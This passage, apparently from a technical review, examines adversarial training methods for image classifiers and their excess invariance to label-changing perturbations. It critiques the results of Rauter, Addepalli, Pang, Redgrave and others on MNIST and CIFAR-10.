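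Accuracy on unaltered digits was 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the network learned wrong labels for digits that still looked like the originals, as would happen if the algorithm's labels were those of the target images. Labels from the source images would not explain the result, because the automated attack often fails to change the digit, so many of those labels would have been correct. The images themselves did not cause the drop, since the same images with human labels left accuracy at 95.0%.

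Using human labels avoided this damage, but the ordinary network's agreement still fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. The human labels raised the adversarially trained network's agreement from 57.9% to 67.0%, but its robust accuracy fell by 37 points, probably because the second stage of training no longer included PGD images.

Rauter and colleagues therefore combined the two stages. They started from the ordinary network and trained it in each round on 1,000 fresh PGD images and the same 500 relabelled ones. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combined training raised agreement by 13 points and lowered robust accuracy by 10.

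To compare the networks, they consider an attacker who uses label-changing images for a share ψ of attacks and PGD for the rest:

combined score = ψ × agreement + (1 − ψ) × robust accuracy

Joint training scores highest when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898, but its advantage is small over much of this range. When the attacker uses both kinds of attack equally often, joint training scores 75.0% and adversarial training alone 73.4%.

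The two kinds of training image can conflict, depending on the norm. Training on the PGD images teaches the network to keep the original label throughout an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. If a relabelled image lies inside that ball, the network has to learn two labels for nearly the same picture. An image from the L0 attack lies outside the ball, so a network could learn both labels.

Rauter and colleagues do not say which norm limited their 500 training images. Their test scores suggest that many of the handmade images were L0 edits or still looked like the original digit. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the L∞-trained model agreed with people's labels on 56% of the L0 images that had changed class, but on at most 16% of the L∞ images that had. The 57.9% agreement in Rauter and colleagues' test is therefore much too high if the test set was mostly L∞ images that had changed class. So their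 experiment may provide little evidence about the conflict inside the ball.

### What 500 training images and 100 test images can show

With 100 test images, 71% agreement has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%. The gain over adversarial training is about 13 images, which is borderline evidence of a real improvement. The loss in robust accuracy is just as uncertain, because Rauter and colleagues also measured it on 100 images.

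Several of the scores, such as 57.9% and 88.9%, cannot be shares of 100 images, which would be whole percentages. They could be averages over several runs or measurements, but the paper doesn't explain them. The ordinary network's 99.9% is also surprisingly high for one with two convolutional layers. Rauter and colleagues trained on all 60,000 training images and stopped when the loss on validation data rose, so the validation data may have come from the test set.

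The scores from joint training also fluctuated during the run. After 923 rounds, the network had 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, both higher than at the end. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping training early, at a point like this. If the result held up, joint training would nearly match the robust accuracy of adversarial training while agreeing with people far more often. But the best of many noisy scores on the same 100 images is likely to be partly luck, so someone would have to choose the stopping point using separate images.

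Every round used the same 500 relabelled images, which makes them easy to memorize. Testing on handmade images is a reasonable check against this, because a person made them in a different way. The results show that training on label-changing images needs human labels and has to continue alongside training on PGD images, but they leave open how far the method could go with more images. Rauter and colleagues call for larger sets, other datasets and other networks, and for future work on defences to report robustness to invariance examples.

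Earlier, in 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss instead of the training images, adding a likelihood term to the usual classification loss to reduce excess invariance. Rauter and colleagues note that Jacobsen's team did not report robustness to sensitivity examples, so the added term's effect on the tradeoff is unknown.

### Softer targets near the edge of the ball

People cannot label the perturbed images that appear during adversarial training, because the attack makes new ones as the model changes. Addepalli and colleagues try to do without human labels in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, a method designed for a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial training, raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%.

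Ideally, they write, a model should keep its prediction on images that keep their class, follow people to the new class on images that change, and be free to answer anything on images that belong to no class. They approximate this with two kinds of attack, one likely to change what people see and one unlikely to. Training has three stages:

1. For the first quarter of training, the radius is a quarter of its final value. The model learns to make the same prediction on a perturbed image as on the original.
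2. The radius then grows steadily. Until it reaches three quarters of its final value, or 12/255, training continues in the same way.
3. Beyond that point, training alternates between the two kinds of attack.

The attack meant to preserve the class raises the model's loss, with a penalty on LPIPS distance, the learned measure of visual difference described earlier. Addepalli and colleagues compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training, because the standard version did not separate changes that alter the class from changes that do not. The target is again the model's prediction on the original image.

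The attack meant to change the class finds a perturbation δ_ref at a reference radius, which is at least as large as the final one. It then cuts this perturbation back to the current radius, which gives a smaller change δ. The loss on the perturbed image is

KL( f(x + δ) ‖ α × f(x) + (1 − α) × f(x + δ_ref) )

Here f gives the model's probability for each class, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight α determines how much of the original prediction to keep. In both cases, training also includes the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image.

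Suppose the model gives a picture of a frog a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer. On the strongly perturbed version, it gives 20% for frog and 80% for deer. With α = 0.8, the target for the milder version is

- frog: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- deer: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24

The target still favours the frog, but the model no longer has to assign it 90% probability. With these predictions, the target would favour the deer only if α were below about 0.43.

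The method uses the model's own prediction in place of a human label. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by observing that large perturbations that fool a robust model tend to look like the other class. But if a strongly perturbed frog image looks like a deer to people and the model still predicts frog, both parts of the target are frog, and training reinforces the error. The method can therefore let a model respond to changes that already affect its predictions, but it cannot identify changes to which the model has become invariant.

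### How much the softer targets help

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training did slightly better than the strongest competing method on the usual scores. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same (80.24% versus 80.47%). Its robust accuracy was 50.88% versus 49.87% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, and 29.56% versus 27.20% at 16/255 under attacks that do not use the model's gradient. The advantage at 16/255 grew to about four percentage points with a larger network.

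Accuracy rose about 15 points, from 64.93% with ordinary adversarial training to 80.24%, but only about 3 of those points come from the LPIPS penalty and the blended target, the two parts of the method meant to follow human labels. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a version without these two parts, which they describe as similar to standard adversarial training, and it still reached 77.16%. The gradual increase in the radius and the other improvements to training therefore account for about 12 points.

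Those two parts also lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, from 24.93% to 22.73%. The model may have correctly changed its predictions on images whose class had changed, which counts as an error under this score, or it may only have become less robust. Human labels for those images would have shown which.

Addepalli and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that the method's extra robustness is mainly against changes that preserve the class. Its advantage was larger on high-contrast images, which are less likely to change class within the radius. Their inference depends on this link between contrast and class changes, which they illustrate with example images. The main results all count the original label as correct. None of these results measures agreement with people on images that have changed class.

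### Moving the decision boundary back

An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin too much in certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same effect and uses a second model as a teacher to reduce it.

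Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds helper examples with deliberately wrong labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes it as an extension of TRADES, a standard method that adds a robustness penalty to the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The extension adds a further penalty based on the helper examples. Training on a perturbed frog image with a label other than "frog" encourages the model to shrink the region it classifies as "frog".

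Excessive margin is closely related to excess invariance. If the margin towards another class is longer than the distance at which people change their answer, the model makes invariance errors on images between the two distances. Even a margin shorter than that distance can reduce accuracy, since a larger frog region may include some unaltered deer. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness. They measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the new boundary is closer to the one people would draw.

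### A robust error that follows the true label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change what the model should predict at every point in the ball. They assume that each image has a true probability for each class, which can vary from one image to the next. The usual robust error compares the model's probabilities on a perturbed image x′ with the true probabilities at the original image x. Their version, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares them with the true probabilities at x′ itself:

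- usual robust error = average over x of the largest D( p(x), f(x′) ) in the ball
- SCORE = average over x of the largest D( p(x′), f(x′) ) in the ball

Here p gives the true probabilities and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Diochnos and colleagues recommended the same correction for hard labels. A model that outputs the true probabilities now has zero error, whereas under the usual definition it is generally not the best possible model.

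Suppose the ball contains only x and one perturbed image x′, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x′. Let D be the difference between the probabilities of "cat".

| Model | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 for both | 0 | 0.3 |
| Says 0.9 and 0.6, the true values | 0.3 | 0 |

The usual error rewards the model that ignores the change.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues cannot minimize SCORE directly. They show that if D obeys the triangle inequality, then

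|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average, over all images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. It depends on the data but not on the model. The upper bound holds because the distance from p(x′) to f(x′) is at most the distance from p(x′) to p(x) plus the distance from p(x) to f(x′).

The upper bound implies that lowering the usual error is at first a reasonable way to lower SCORE. The lower bound implies that this stops working once the usual error falls below C, because pushing it further towards zero forces SCORE up towards C. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached that value, by which point the model had become smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adversarially trained models start to overfit and why stopping training early helps.

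In their experiments on photographs, they replace the usual KL loss with squared error, which mostly improves accuracy on unaltered images. With TRADES and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.50%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 49.14% to 49.44%. With a much larger network and a million generated training images, accuracy on unaltered images was 88.57%, compared with 86.94% in earlier work, and accuracy under attack was 63.74%, compared with 63.58%.

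None of this tests invariance errors, because Pang and colleagues assume in their evaluation that the most likely class never changes inside the ball. Under that assumption, SCORE for hard labels equals ordinary robust error, so they keep the usual benchmark. They criticize the usual loss for enforcing constant probabilities when only the most likely class should stay constant. SCORE's definition would also cover an image whose class changes, but their training still gives such an image the old label.

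Squared error may do less harm than cross-entropy on images that have changed class but keep their old label. If a model is confident of the new class and gives the old one a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9 and keeps growing as that probability falls, while squared error never exceeds 2. Testing models trained with squared error on label-changing images would show whether this difference matters.

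### A separate radius for each image

Another remedy is to train the model on each image with a radius just below that image's label-changing distance. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed "instance adaptive" adversarial training in 2019, and Addepalli and colleagues credit them with observing that the label-changing distance varies between images.

A single safe radius has to be small enough for the images whose true label changes under the smallest edits. If each image had its own radius, the handmade edits on MNIST suggest that the L∞ radius could be as large as 0.3 for perhaps three quarters of the digits.

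The right radius is hard to find. Asking people to search for the smallest label-changing edit to each of 60,000 training digits would be very expensive. Contrast might be an easier guide for photographs, but Addepalli and colleagues use it to evaluate models, not to set training radii.

The model could also set the radii itself. Friendly Adversarial Training comes close to this by stopping the attack on an image once the model has misclassified it a set number of times. In Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests at a radius of 16/255, it was 75.27% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 64.93% for ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy under the GAMA attack was lower, at 22.93% compared with 26.73%.

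This approach has the same weakness as using the model's prediction in place of a human label. If the model is too invariant around a digit, it keeps predicting the original label for the perturbed versions, so the attack continues to the full radius. The approach is therefore least likely to reduce the radius for the images that most need it.

Even a perfect radius for each image might not be enough. It would stop training from enforcing wrong labels, but the model could still learn overly robust features. The MNIST models trained at the fairly safe radius of 0.1 were already too invariant to larger perturbations.

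### Protecting the object from perturbation

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, change the shape of the region instead of its size. A map marks which parts of each training image matter for recognizing the object. The attack runs as usual, and the method then sets the perturbation to zero wherever the map says that the image matters:

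new perturbation = perturbation × (1 − map)

The map is 1 on important pixel values and 0 elsewhere. The model therefore learns to ignore changes to the background but not changes to the object. During testing, the attacker may change any part of the image.

For a collection of bird photographs, they used hand-drawn outlines of the birds. They also made maps automatically by taking the gradient of another robust network and marking the smallest set of pixel values that accounted for half of the gradient's total size. Some of the automatic maps included parts of the background, such as a hummingbird feeder. A feeder often appears with a hummingbird but doesn't determine the bird's species, so a model trained with such a map can stay sensitive to something people would ignore.

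This method suits changes that remove or damage an object. If erasing the left side of an 8 turns it into a 3, the map would probably cover that side, so training would not teach the model to ignore the change. Turning a 1 into a 7 adds a bar to an empty part of the image. If the map covers only the stroke of the 1, training still teaches the model to ignore a faint bar beside it. A map for digits would need to include the places where a new stroke could change the class.

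The results on standard benchmarks are mixed. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 74.39% to 82.34%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 28.40% to 35.10%. With a larger WideResNet, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.85% to 86.07%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. Redgrave and Czajka describe robustness at the larger radii as comparable or improved, which does not fit the WideResNet's nine-point loss.

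Their ResNet-18 baseline is also weak. Pang and colleagues trained the same type of network with ordinary adversarial training and reached 82.46% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.39% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both figures are higher than the new method's, so part of its apparent gain on this network may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) takes the opposite approach to the method that protects the object. It reduces the perturbation outside the important regions, which concentrates the training changes on the object. With the ResNet-18, PART had a robust accuracy of 34.89% at 8/255, almost the same as the other method's 35.10%. One would still expect PART to encourage more invariance to changes in the object, which the benchmarks don't measure but a set of label-changing images could test.

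Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether images from the bird collection had been perturbed. Participants usually missed the smallest changes but noticed most changes of 4/255 or more, including over 80% of those at 8/255. They did not have to name the species, so the study does not show whether any of the birds had changed class.
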